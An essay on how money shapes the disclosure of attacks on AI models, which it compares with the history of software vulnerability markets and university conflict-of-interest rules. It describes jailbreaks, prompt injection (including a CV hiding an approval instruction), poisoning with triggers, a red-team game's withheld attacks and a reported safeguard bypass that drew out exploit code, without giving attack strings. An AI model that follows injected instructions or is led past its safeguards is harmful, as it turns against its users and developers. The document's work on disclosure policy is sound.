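# How Commercial Incentives Shape the Publication of Attacks on AI Systems

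## Attacks on AI systems and what can happen to a new one

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate input or procedure that makes the system break its rules, leak information or act against its user. People at universities, security firms, government institutes and AI developers look for attacks, as do many hobbyists. Much of this work is red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Whoever finds a new attack must decide whether to publish it, withhold it or build it into a product. Money affects this decision because AI developers pay for reports, security firms use attacks in testing tools and filters, and a striking demonstration attracts customers. People also withhold attacks for reasons unrelated to money, and outsiders may not be able to tell which kind of reason applies.

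### The main kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the closest thing the field has to a standard vocabulary. It sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and what the attacker controls. Six kinds of attack matter here.

- An adversarial example is an ordinary input with small changes that make a model misread it, so that an image classifier takes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign.
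- A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as help with a weapon.
- Prompt injection hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email or a web page, and so lets a stranger redirect what somebody else's assistant does. (The NIST authors call this the indirect form.)
- Data extraction gets a model to reveal private text, such as passages from its training data or the operator's hidden instructions.
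- Model theft, or model extraction, recovers details of a model's design or internal parameters, which helps a rival copy it.
- Poisoning tampers with the training data or the training process so that the finished model misbehaves, sometimes only when a trigger of the attacker's choosing appears.

Jailbreaks dominate the literature. The taxonomy in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) has 316 entries for jailbreaking, 47 for prompt injection and 35 for the various ways of extracting information. These counts reflect what researchers have catalogued, not which attacks do the most damage. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection as widely considered the foremost threat to AI agents, which are models that use tools and act on a person's behalf.

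Jailbreaks and prompt injections also differ in who gets hurt, which affects the case for making an attack public. The user carries out a jailbreak, and a bystander who hears about it can do very little. But when the user is the victim, as in a prompt injection, a warning can help people protect themselves, for example by cutting off an agent's access to their email.

### Published, withheld, productized

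Productizing a finding means making it part of a paid product, such as a scanner, a testing service or a guardrail (a filter or monitor placed around a model to block harmful inputs or outputs). Productizing combines easily with publishing and withholding because an attack has separable parts: the idea, the code that generates attacks, the attack string (the exact text of an attack that works) and the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal). For example, a paper can report success rates without including any strings, and a company can publish its method while selling access to its attack library, the stored collection of attacks that work.

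*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) was written mostly by researchers at Lakera, a company that sells AI security software, with two co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The team had 947 players attack ten simulated AI applications in a game, which yielded 194,331 distinct attacks, 10,935 of them successful. They re-ran the successful attacks against seven models and picked the seven strongest for each of 30 test settings. They withheld these 210 attacks but published the method, the evaluation code and a dataset of weaker attacks, and said they were contacting the affected model providers before releasing the data.

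The 210 withheld attacks are much stronger than those in the open data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the withheld attacks score 0.56 on average and the open ones score 0.18. The authors cited the risk of misuse and the worry that model providers would overfit to the test, and both are good reasons for the split. But a security company also has an obvious use for 210 strong attacks that its competitors lack, and the split would look the same if that had been the motive.

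A company that finds an attack sometimes reports it to a government. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials about it, according to *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026). On June 12, three days after the launch, the government imposed export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for everyone. The government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). General access to Fable 5 returned on July 1.

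Most of what the public knows about the technique comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The technique got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. That may well be right, but Anthropic had strong reasons to play the finding down, and readers can't check it from this description alone. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business and also builds its own, so it could have had a commercial motive either to speak up or to stay quiet.

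A five-step scale covers what the public ends up with in cases like these.

- Level 4, full release: the attack strings and the code that produces them are public.
- Level 3, partial release: code or weaker strings are public, and the strongest attacks are not. The Lakera project sits here.
- Level 2, method only: the public gets an account of how the attack works, usually with success rates, but no strings and no code.
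- Level 1, result only: people learn that an attack exists and what it achieved, without learning how. The Amazon finding sits about here.
- Level 0, no public trace.

The scale does not show who received an attack privately, so this has to be noted separately in each case. A Level 0 attack may have reached the affected developer, an intelligence agency, or every subscriber to a threat feed (a paid service that delivers information about new attacks). The scale also does not measure danger, since a clear Level 2 description can be enough for a skilled reader to rebuild the attack. Nobody can count the attacks at Level 0, so evidence about them has to come from contracts that require silence, people who later talk, and products whose makers must have got their attacks from somewhere.

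### Why there may be no fix to wait for

The standard compromise in ordinary software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the affected company first and publishes after a fix or an agreed time. Companies usually fix the flaw, and the deadline keeps those that stall from delaying publication indefinitely. This arrangement is poorly suited to attacks on language models.

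In SQL injection, a well-understood software flaw, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this completely by using queries that keep commands and data apart. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent fix. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application. The model receives the request and the CV as one run of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. Blocking known phrases does not help much, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

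Bazinska and colleagues similarly regard the weaknesses as "insecure features rather than bugs to be patched", because following instructions in plain language is what makes these models useful.

Many attacks also transfer from one model to another. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that companies receiving a report do not pass it on by default, so anyone who finds a flaw shared by many systems has to report it to each developer. If the finder publishes once the first developer has a fix, the other developers' users are exposed. However, the Lakera team found that attacks lost much of their strength when moved to a different task.

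People still disagree about how fixable these problems are. Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used machine-learning algorithms lack security proofs of the kind cryptographers have, so developers adopt defences because they seem to work, and a new discovery may undo them. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that every frontier model the institute tested had been jailbroken. But the effort required had gone up a lot, rising for some models from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Anthropic said at the end of June 2026 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

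Google holds that fixing jailbreaks needs long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, writing that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Fable 5 episode partly supports them. In under three weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small model that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more innocent coding requests than before. Anthropic also concedes in a footnote that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to patch than jailbreaks.

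Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a fix. Developers can often block a particular technique quickly, but the underlying susceptibility remains, and no fix reaches copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. "Publish after the fix" is therefore ambiguous. A researcher who wants to publish can insist that a fix means blocking the technique, in which case the Amazon researchers' wait would have been over by July. A developer who would prefer silence can insist that the model must no longer be susceptible to that kind of attack, which may never happen.

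### Who gains from openness and who from secrecy

Most of the people involved have something to gain either way.

| Actor | Gains from openness | Gains from secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Academic researcher | Publications, credit, results that others can check | Material for the next paper, good relations with developers, less legal exposure |
| Spinout (a company founded to commercialize university research) | Scientific standing that attracts customers and staff | Techniques that rivals lack |
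| Security vendor | Publicity, and proof that the threat is real | An attack library or threat feed that customers will pay for |
| Bounty operator (runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws under stated terms) | More participants, since many want public credit | Control over timing, and developers who trust the programme |
| AI developer | Free outside testing, defences shared across the industry | Time to respond, fewer imitators, less embarrassment |
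| Government institute | A public warning, and pressure on developers | Early access to models, and dangerous detail kept from adversaries |

The AI developer's row is the best documented. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models stand up to outside testing and they grade the reports themselves. Legal liability adds to this incentive, since a written record of known risks might later help someone suing the company. Barton-Cooper once emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, a universal jailbreak with evidence that it drew out chemical weapons guidance, and received only an automated reply. The incentive the two describe is plausible, although neither is a neutral observer (Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers).

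The draft severity scale that Anthropic published after the Fable 5 episode has four components, one of which is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the maximum score on that component, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. This is a sensible way to measure immediate risk, but it also means that a reporter's silence can lower the official severity of a flaw in the developer's own product.

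Security vendors may want to advertise the threat of attacks without letting anyone test their defences. David C tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. If a vendor published strong attack strings, customers could test such claims, but competitors would get the strings too. Two government bodies, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute, welcomed bounty programmes for safeguard bypasses but listed how public these programmes should be as an open question, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

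### Telling money apart from the other reasons

People most readily give misuse as the reason for withholding an attack, and it is a serious one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. Test contamination is less dramatic but probably just as common. Once the attacks in a test are public, developers can tune their models to them, and a good score no longer means much.

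The law can also deter people from publishing attacks. Probing a model for harmful output usually breaches its developer's terms of use, and the available safe harbours, which are promises not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith, may not cover jailbreaks. Some material, above all child sexual abuse imagery, is illegal to hold for any purpose, so even keeping the evidence is a risk. Only one of the twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed gave any guidance on such material. Politics can deter people too. Since June 2026, anyone with a jailbreak of a leading model has known that a report might cause all users to lose access to the product if it reaches the wrong people. Some attacks also stay unpublished because nobody got round to writing them up.

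The stated reason is weak evidence of whether money or one of these other reasons decided a case, since a company with a commercial motive would cite misuse too. Contracts, sales pages and the list of who received the attack are better evidence. A finder who fears misuse has good reason to tell the affected developers, who can block the attack, and to vet any customer who gets a copy. Selling the attack to others while withholding it from those developers suggests a commercial motive, though someone building a test might also withhold it to stop developers training on the answers.

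Timing helps to separate those two. The worry about contamination should end when the test is retired, and the worry about misuse should fade as developers block the technique and the old models go out of service. If an attack stays private after that while customers still pay for it, the secrecy is hard to explain without a commercial motive. Comparing how commercial and non-commercial finders handle similar attacks would also help. By these standards, the reason for withholding the 210 attacks from the Lakera project remains unclear. The government co-authors had no product to protect and put their names to the same split, which is slight evidence against the commercial reading. Releasing the 210 attacks once the benchmark has been replaced would be stronger evidence against it.

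## How software vulnerabilities became a market

People who found flaws in ordinary software had to choose whether to publish, withhold or sell them long before anyone attacked language models. A flaw that lets an attacker misuse a program is called a vulnerability. Many finders also write an exploit, which is working code that uses the flaw. A vulnerability is a zero-day until the software's maker releases a patch. In the early 1990s, finders could usually hope for no more than credit in a public notice. By 2015, a broker called Zerodium was offering a million dollars for a set of iPhone exploits, provided the finder told nobody else.

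### From silence to mailing lists

Software makers at first had little reason to fix flaws that their customers had never heard of. In 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disabled a good part of the early internet, Carnegie Mellon University set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) with US military research funding. CERT/CC took reports from unpaid volunteers, checked them, told the software's maker and published a free advisory once a patch was available.

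CERT/CC waited to publish for as long as the software's maker wanted, which annoyed many of the people sending in reports. From 1993, some of them posted their findings in full, often with exploit code, on a mailing list called Bugtraq. This practice, called full disclosure, is Level 4 on the scale of what the public ends up with. Its defenders argued that publishing an exploit shames the maker into fixing the flaw and lets administrators protect themselves in the meantime. But it also gives attackers a way to exploit the flaw. In 2000, CERT/CC compromised by promising to publish 45 days after a report, whether or not a patch existed.

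With both CERT/CC and Bugtraq, finders earned reputation, and they could earn it only by publishing their work. In *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security*, Schneier argues that hunting for flaws used to make software safer because finders had this selfish interest in telling people what they found.

### The first buyers

In 1995, Netscape offered cash and merchandise for security flaws in a test version of its browser, but few companies copied the idea. Security firms changed the trade by buying flaws in other companies' products. iDefense started its purchase programme in 2002, recruiting people who had posted on Bugtraq and similar lists. Pedram Amini, the first person to check submissions at iDefense, explains the plan in Fisher's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* (2021), an oral history of the business. iDefense would buy a flaw, report it to the maker, and give advance notice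 of it to customers who paid for its information feed.

In 2005 TippingPoint, which made equipment for blocking attacks on networks, launched the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) on similar lines. ZDI now belongs to the security company Trend Micro, whose customers get protection filters as early as the day a product's maker hears of a flaw, according to ZDI's *Disclosure Policy*. Customers do not learn what the flaw is, because ZDI encrypts the filters and describes them only in general terms. ZDI also promises in its *FAQs* that it will never resell a vulnerability. Finders who break exclusivity lose their place in the programme. According to Gray Hat Hacking's *Zero Day Initiative*, ZDI also gave the details in confidence to other security companies, including competitors, at least in its early years.

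A finder who sells a flaw to ZDI therefore sells the right to disclose it first. ZDI's paying customers are protected while the public waits for an advisory. *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) reports that ZDI bought 82 vulnerabilities in 2006 and disclosed 57 that year. Flaws bought late in the year would still have been waiting for patches, so the gap isn't evidence of suppression.

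In January 2007, iDefense offered a modest $8,000 for flaws in Windows Vista. A researcher complained on a mailing list that they had sold flaws in obscure products for more. Simon Smith then offered to arrange legal sales of working exploits, some for over $75,000 each (quoted in a reply by Jim, 2007).

### Governments pay for silence

Charlie Miller's paper gives the best account of such a sale. Miller, who had worked at the US National Security Agency (NSA) for five years, found a flaw in a common Linux program in mid-2005. The NSA reviews what its former staff publish, and a dispute over whether the finding was classified lasted until July 2006. A friend with government contacts then offered the exploit to several agencies for a 10% cut. One agency offered $10,000. Another agreed to pay $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and Miller handed it over for testing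 before being paid. After two nervous weeks, he settled for $50,000 with no conditions.

Miller next tried to sell a PowerPoint exploit for an acquaintance. They agreed on a price of $12,000 with a security company, but the sale failed when Miller learned that Microsoft had already patched the flaw.

Miller attributes much of the difficulty of trading vulnerabilities to the nature of the goods. A seller cannot prove that a vulnerability is real without showing it, and a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. Even a vague description can tell an expert where to look. The seller also still knows the secret after the sale and might sell it to someone else. Prices were guesswork, and the estimates Miller gathered for a flaw in Internet Explorer implied prices from $5,000 to $250,000.

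Buyers who paid the higher prices were paying for exclusivity. Lucas Adamski, who worked on security at Mozilla, told Fisher that underground buyers pay for a finished exploit that nobody else has, which is quite different from what a bounty buys. A government that wants to break into phones needs the flaw to stay open, so it pays mostly for the finder's silence. By about 2012, Schneier writes, the companies in the exploit trade ranged from start-ups such as Endgame to defence contractors such as Raytheon. At a conference that year, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian argued that software companies would never outbid the US government (Cluley, 2012, *Google and Microsoft can't outbid the US govt*). The French firm VUPEN broke Google's Chrome browser at a public contest in 2012, and its chief executive told Forbes that it would not give Google the details even for a million dollars.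 It was keeping them for its customers. The audience learned only that Chrome could be broken and by whom, which was Level 1 disclosure and also promoted VUPEN effectively.

### Lawyers, a contest and a short sale

Legal threats also influenced what the public learned about vulnerabilities. In July 2005 Michael Lynn, an employee of the security company Internet Security Systems (ISS), was due to show the Black Hat conference that an attacker could run code on Cisco's routers, which carried much of the internet's traffic. Cisco objected, ISS withdrew the talk, and workers tore its pages out of the printed conference book. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway, leaving out details needed to copy the attack. Cisco and ISS went to court, and Lynn quickly settled, promising not to discuss the material again, but copies of the slides spread online. Some months before the talk, Cisco had patched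 the flaw but hadn't made clear how serious it was, so the talk was most useful to customers who had put off installing the patch. Lynn also benefited, and soon had a job at Juniper, a rival of Cisco.

Apple had more success in stopping a talk. Dragos Ruiu, who ran the CanSecWest conference, told Fisher that he had sent Apple an advance copy of a presentation on flaws in its products. Apple's lawyer sent the speaker a cease-and-desist letter. The speaker, who had been in trouble with the police over hacking as a boy, dropped out, which kept the findings from the public. Ruiu responded in 2007 with a contest, Pwn2Own, in which anyone who could break into a MacBook could keep it. Dino Dai Zovi, who said he entered to show off, found a way in, and ZDI bought the details for $10,000. The contest became a yearly event at which people broke into Apple's products in front of reporters.

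Miller once prepared two exploits for Apple's Safari browser for the contest, then learned that each contestant could win only once. He saw nothing to gain from reporting the second one to Apple, so he kept it and won with it the following year. As Miller admits in Fisher's history, Safari's users were exposed during that year to anyone else who had found the same flaw.

MedSec, a small security company, found weaknesses in pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical. Instead of telling St. Jude, it went to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that practices short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. In August 2016, after shorting St. Jude's stock, Muddy Waters published a report on the weaknesses. MedSec's pay depended partly on the profit. St. Jude's shares fell about 5% that day. The report described what the attacks could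 do, such as draining a battery, but omitted the technical details.

MedSec's chief executive defended the plan by saying that St. Jude had a history of neglecting security. St. Jude sued, and researchers at the University of Michigan disputed part of the evidence. But in January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed that the home transmitters used with the implants were vulnerable, and St. Jude issued a patch. Patients arguably ended up safer, but for several months they knew about a danger they could do nothing about. A short seller needs an alarming result to become public but does not need to publish the method. It also has a strong reason not to warn the company, since a quick patch would spoil the trade.

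### No More Free Bugs

Researchers who reported flaws for free noticed that others were being paid. At CanSecWest in March 2009, Miller, Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov held up a cardboard sign reading "No More Free Bugs" and urged researchers to stop reporting flaws unpaid. Miller estimated that a flaw another contestant had just used at Pwn2Own, where the prize was $5,000, could easily have sold for $50,000, according to Threatpost's *No more free bugs for software vendors*. In a mailing-list post that April, *No more free bugs (and WOOT)*, Miller (2009) wondered what would happen if nobody reported anything for a year, and proposed that the big software companies pay into a common fund, perhaps held at CERT. Rutkowska (2009), a well-known security researcher, replied in the same thread that she saw no reason why the companies would pay.

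Rutkowska was right in the short run. Miller told Fisher that many people did stop reporting vulnerabilities, and that the companies were delighted. Fewer reports meant fewer patches, which made the software look more secure, so the strike put no pressure on the companies.

The larger software companies started paying within a few years, though probably more because of competition than the campaign. Google's bounty programme paid $5,000 for a flaw in Windows because an attack on Chrome had relied on it. Katie Moussouris, then at Microsoft, recalls in Decipher's *Uprising in the Valley* that the payment helped her free up some budget.

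### Does a market for flaws leave users better off?

Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, tried to answer this with a mathematical model of a buyer like iDefense. In the model, a friendly researcher and an attacker race to find a single flaw. The buyer is an intermediary that pays the researcher a reward for the flaw and sells software users a subscription that protects against it. The intermediary sets the reward and the subscription fee first, and then everyone else responds, including the users, who decide whether to subscribe.

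Users differ in how much they stand to lose. Suppose their exposure, θ, is spread evenly between 0 and a maximum m, and an attack costs a user θ². A subscription that prevents an attack with probability K is then worth θ²K, and users subscribe when this exceeds the fee. For a share s of users to stay out, the fee must equal the subscription's value to a user with exposure sm, which is Km²s². Revenue is that fee times the share who pay, 1 − s, and it peaks at s = 2/3. The intermediary therefore serves only the third of users with the most to lose, whatever the values of K and m. Those subscribers pay fees equal to nearly two-thirds of the losses they avoid.

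The intermediary then has a reason to do something worse, which is to leak flaws once its subscribers are safe. Suppose the researcher would find a flaw with probability a and the attacker with probability b. If the intermediary keeps the flaw secret, a subscription helps only when both would have found it and the researcher got there first, so the chance that it helps, K, is ab/2. If the intermediary leaks the flaw, a subscription is worth more because every flaw the intermediary buys leads to an attack on non-subscribers, and K rises to a(1 − b/2). With a and b both at one half, K rises from 0.125 to 0.375, and the best fee triples.

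Kannan and Telang compare this with a public coordinator like CERT/CC, which warns everyone and pays nothing, and with a publicly funded coordinator that warns everyone and pays rewards. The table's figures come from their formulas, using the values from their graphs (m = 10 and a cost-of-effort parameter of 6) and assuming that nobody finds the flaw without effort.

| Arrangement | Chance that the attacker finds the flaw first | Average loss per user, including fees |
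|---|---|---|
| Public coordinator, no rewards | 42% | 13.9 |
| Seller that leaks | 22% | 19.0 |
| Seller that cannot leak | 37% | 12.9 |
| Publicly funded buyer that warns everyone | 25% | 8.4 |

In this case the unpaid coordinator is useless because it gets no reports, yet users are still better off with it than with the leaking seller. The seller's rewards nearly halve the attacker's chance of finding the flaw first, but its leaks raise a non-subscriber's overall chance of being attacked from 42% to 69%. The publicly funded buyer does best even after counting the cost of its rewards, about 2.4 per user, which taxpayers bear.

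With a ban on leaking, the market does slightly better here than the unpaid coordinator. That advantage disappears once each side has more than about a 12% chance of finding the flaw without trying, because volunteers would then have reported many flaws for free, and the coordinator would have warned all users rather than the third that the market warns.

This result depends on several assumptions. The seller is a monopolist, and leaking does not expose it to lawsuits, harm its reputation or lose it future business. Subscribers never pass on what they learn. The model leaves out the software's maker, so the market cannot affect how quickly flaws are patched. The friendly researcher, by definition, never sells to criminals or keeps a flaw for next year's contest, which removes the main argument for buying flaws.

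### What the purchase programmes did in practice

Defenders of programmes like ZDI usually argue that these programmes bring in reports that would otherwise have gone elsewhere or nowhere. Miller's spare Safari exploit shows that this can happen, although ZDI already existed then and he did not sell it the flaw. But a buyer paying a few thousand dollars could not have attracted many people who had a $50,000 government offer. It more likely attracted people who would have posted their findings for free or never written them up. That is still useful, and ZDI has grown from 532 registered researchers, by Miller's count, to more than 19,000, by its own.

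If the leak theory is right, flaws that came through a market should have led to more attacks. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) examined two years of security alerts and found that these flaws were as likely as others to be exploited, but that the exploits came later and produced fewer alerts. The journal version also reports a lower risk of exploitation. Sellers do not offer a random sample of flaws, so some of the difference may come from what the programmes chose to buy. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a seller that routinely leaks.

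ZDI's rules are close to the version of the model in which the seller cannot leak. Some newer policies are looser. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, revised in March 2026, allows the security company to give customers the details of a flaw while the maker is still working on a patch. The details help customers defend themselves, but customers can also pass them on, a possibility the model excludes.

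### Deadlines

ZDI promised early on to report the flaws it bought to the software's makers, but for its first five years it set them no deadline for a fix. By the summer of 2010, about 120 of the flaws it had reported were still unfixed, some after three years, according to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*. These delays were in one respect good for ZDI's business, because its customers had a filter that few others had until the flaw was fixed. ZDI nevertheless announced that it would publish a limited advisory after six months, whether or not there was a patch.

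eWeek's *ZDI Releases Advisory on Unpatched Zero Days* reported the result six months later. ZDI had reported 186 flaws in that time, and makers had patched 89% of them. ZDI published the remaining 22 in a paragraph each. In the view of Ullrich, in *Tippingpoint Releases Details on Unpatched Bugs*, this was usually too little to build an exploit from but might help someone find the flaw again. ZDI later cut the limit to 120 days and says in *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs from Faulty Patches* that makers got faster as a result.

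Some makers objected when ZDI published flaws in their products. In September 2018, ZDI published flaws in a product whose maker had missed the deadline, and within days the company's lawyers contacted Trend Micro's. The company insisted both that it had never seen the reports and that it had already patched the flaws, a ZDI employee recounts in *Of ISOs and Attorneys*.

Google made disclosure deadlines famous with Project Zero, a team of salaried researchers it set up in 2014 to look for flaws in anybody's software and publish them after 90 days. The team sells nothing, so the incentives in Kannan and Telang's model do not apply to it, but Google competes with many of the companies whose flaws it publishes. In January 2015 Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, and Microsoft complained publicly that this felt less like principle than like a "gotcha"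 that might hurt customers. By Project Zero's own figures, software makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018.

These figures all come from organizations defending their own deadlines, and none has a comparison group. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) provides a comparison, using records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to examine software makers' behaviour before and after a flaw became public. At any given moment, a maker that had not yet patched was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was already public. Makers also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than closed-source companies.

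Publication may do more harm than good even when it speeds up patching. In separate work with Anand Nandkumar, Arora and Telang found that a patch for a previously secret flaw set off a spike in attacks, which then died down. Attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw, and many users install the patch late.

### What carries over to AI models

Much of the trade in software vulnerabilities has carried over to AI almost unchanged. In *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility*, Mozilla presents 0DIN, its bounty programme for AI models, as a descendant of Netscape's bounty, iDefense and ZDI. Miller's difficulty in proving a flaw without revealing it is probably worse for jailbreaks, since many are a single idea that a buyer could use after hearing it once. Demonstrating a jailbreak on a hosted model also sends the attack string to the developer's servers, which makes it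 harder to promise a buyer that the developer will never see it, unless the seller tests it locally on an open-weight model instead.

The companies' delight at No More Free Bugs should worry anyone who relies on AI developers' safety records. Miller and the researchers who joined him made software look safer by withholding the bugs they found, and a researcher who withholds a jailbreak makes a model look safer in the same way.

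The race between researchers and attackers in Kannan and Telang's model is a poor fit for language models. Rewards help in their model because there is only one flaw, and a researcher who finds it before the attacker does can protect people. Language models seem to have a practically endless supply of attacks. Developers may learn a good deal by paying researchers to find a thousand of them, but attackers will still have plenty to find. The case for rewards in AI therefore has to rest mostly on what developers learn about whole classes of attack.

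Disclosure deadlines for software apply partly to AI systems. A developer can protect every user of a hosted model at once by adding a filter, while software users have to install patches themselves. Ninety days therefore looks generous, given that Anthropic blocked the Amazon technique in less than three weeks. But a jailbreak published after the filter is in place may still help people invent variants that the filter misses, and for open-weight models a deadline can only push the developer to improve future models.

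Governments buy phone exploits, but it is less clear whether they will buy attacks on AI. An agency would have an obvious use for a prompt injection that worked on a foreign official's AI assistant, and would want to keep it secret. It would probably have less use for a jailbreak, which mostly gets a model to help the person typing, because an agency that wants an unrestricted model can run its own.

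The biggest difference may be who has to hear about a flaw. CERT/CC had to warn millions of users because each of them had to act. With hosted models, telling a handful of developers can protect nearly everyone, which makes a public coordinator much cheaper to run. Such coordinators exist, but Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers had barely heard of CERT/CC and bodies like it, even though eight of the twelve reporting systems they surveyed coordinate with other organizations, including CERT/CC. iDefense could fairly argue that it had no practical way to protect people who did not subscribe, but a company that sells protection against attacks on the leading hosted models cannot, because it could warn most of the affected developers in an afternoon.

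## Financial conflicts of interest in university research

A professor who finds a new attack on an AI model may also own part of a company that sells protection against it. US law has encouraged academics to commercialize their work since 1980, and funders and universities have rules for the resulting conflicts of interest, which are financial or other ties that could influence how someone does or reports research. These rules mostly guard against bias in published work and do little to stop a researcher from leaving a finding unpublished so their company can use it.

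### How universities came to own inventions

Before 1980, the US government usually kept the rights to inventions it funded. Reformers complained that companies had licensed fewer than 5% of the government's roughly 28,000 patents. That figure was somewhat misleading, because many of the patents came from defence contractors that could have kept the rights but hadn't wanted them.

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities, other non-profits and small businesses keep the rights to inventions they made with federal funding. Under the standard terms, a university must report an invention to the funding agency within two months of the inventor reporting it to the university, and then has two years to decide whether to keep the rights. If it keeps them, it must file for a patent, share royalties with the inventor and give the government a free licence. It can also license the patent to a company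 the inventor has founded, which is how many spinouts start.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US academic computer science, applies the same patent terms to everyone it funds, including large companies. NSF claims no rights to inventions by students on its fellowships, according to its *Chapter XI*. When neither the university nor the inventor wants a patent, NSF encourages them to publish promptly.

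Patents delay publication more often than they prevent it. Most countries refuse to patent an invention that has already been published, so universities prefer to file first, and the patent itself describes the invention publicly. Patents are poorly suited to attacks on AI. An attack string can hardly be patented, and a patent on a method for generating attacks would reveal the method to competitors and developers. A company that wants to keep an attack to itself will usually do better with a trade secret, which never has to become public.

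### What researchers must declare

The more detailed of the two main sets of federal rules comes from the Public Health Service (PHS), a group of health agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They cover only PHS-funded research, so they exclude most work on AI attacks, but some universities use similar thresholds for all their sponsored research. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The rules set out a five-step process.

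1. By the time of the grant application, everyone responsible for the design, conduct or reporting of the research declares their significant financial interests to a university official. They include those of a spouse and dependent children.
2. The official decides whether an interest is related to the research and, if so, whether it could "directly and significantly affect" how the researchers design, conduct or report it. If it could, it is a conflict.
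3. The university writes a plan to manage the conflict before it spends any of the grant.
4. The university reports the conflict to the funder. If a senior member of the project has the conflict, it also publishes the details online or gives them to anyone who asks.
5. Researchers update their declarations every year, and within 30 days of acquiring a new interest.

A management plan might require researchers to disclose the conflict when they publish, or it might appoint an independent monitor. It might also remove someone from part of the project or make them sell their shares. If the university or the researcher fails to identify or manage a conflict in time, the university must review the research for bias and tell the funder if it finds any. eCFR's *Responsible Prospective Contractors* (2011) sets out a matching rule for research that PHS pays for under contract.

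The NSF rules, in NSF's *Chapter IX*, follow similar steps but are looser. They apply to organizations with more than fifty employees.

| | PHS | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Payments from a company | Declare above $5,000 a year | Declare above $10,000 a year |
| Shares in a public company | Declare if shares and payments together exceed $5,000 | Declare if worth over $10,000 or over 5% of the company |
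| Shares in a private company | Declare any | Declare if worth over $10,000 or over 5% of the company |
| When the funder hears of a conflict | Whenever the university finds one | Only if the university cannot manage it, or lets the work proceed without conditions |

PHS also used the $10,000 threshold until a 2011 revision, according to Policy & Medicine's *National Institutes of Health Final Rule on Conflict of Interest Summary* (2011). Suppose a computer scientist owns 2% of a private AI security company, a stake worth $8,000. The scientist would have to declare it on a PHS grant, but federal rules would not require this on an NSF grant. A founder with 20% would have to declare the stake on both, even if the shares were worth almost nothing.

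A university can also let NSF-funded work go ahead without conditions despite a conflict if it decides that conditions would be ineffective or unfair, and that scientific progress, technology transfer or public welfare outweighs the possible harm.

### Carnegie Mellon's rules for start-ups

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have produced well-known attacks on language models. Zico Kolter, a professor there, co-founded the AI security company Gray Swan and joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

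Carnegie Mellon University applies thresholds close to the PHS ones to all its sponsored research, according to its *Compliance with Conflict of Interest in Research Requirements* (2023). Anyone named in a proposal or budget, including students, must declare their financial interests. In one example from the guidelines, a professor founds a private company using technology from her lab. She must declare her shares, and the university then decides whether they create a conflict, based partly on whether the research could affect their value.

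Under Carnegie Mellon University's *Guidance for Startups*, a founder who wants the company to take part in university research must tell everyone on the project about their connection to the company, can work for only one side of the collaboration, and may also need a management plan. If the company plays no part in the founder's university research, the compliance office generally requires no conflict management. The university treats outside consulting the same way in its *Guidance for Consulting*.

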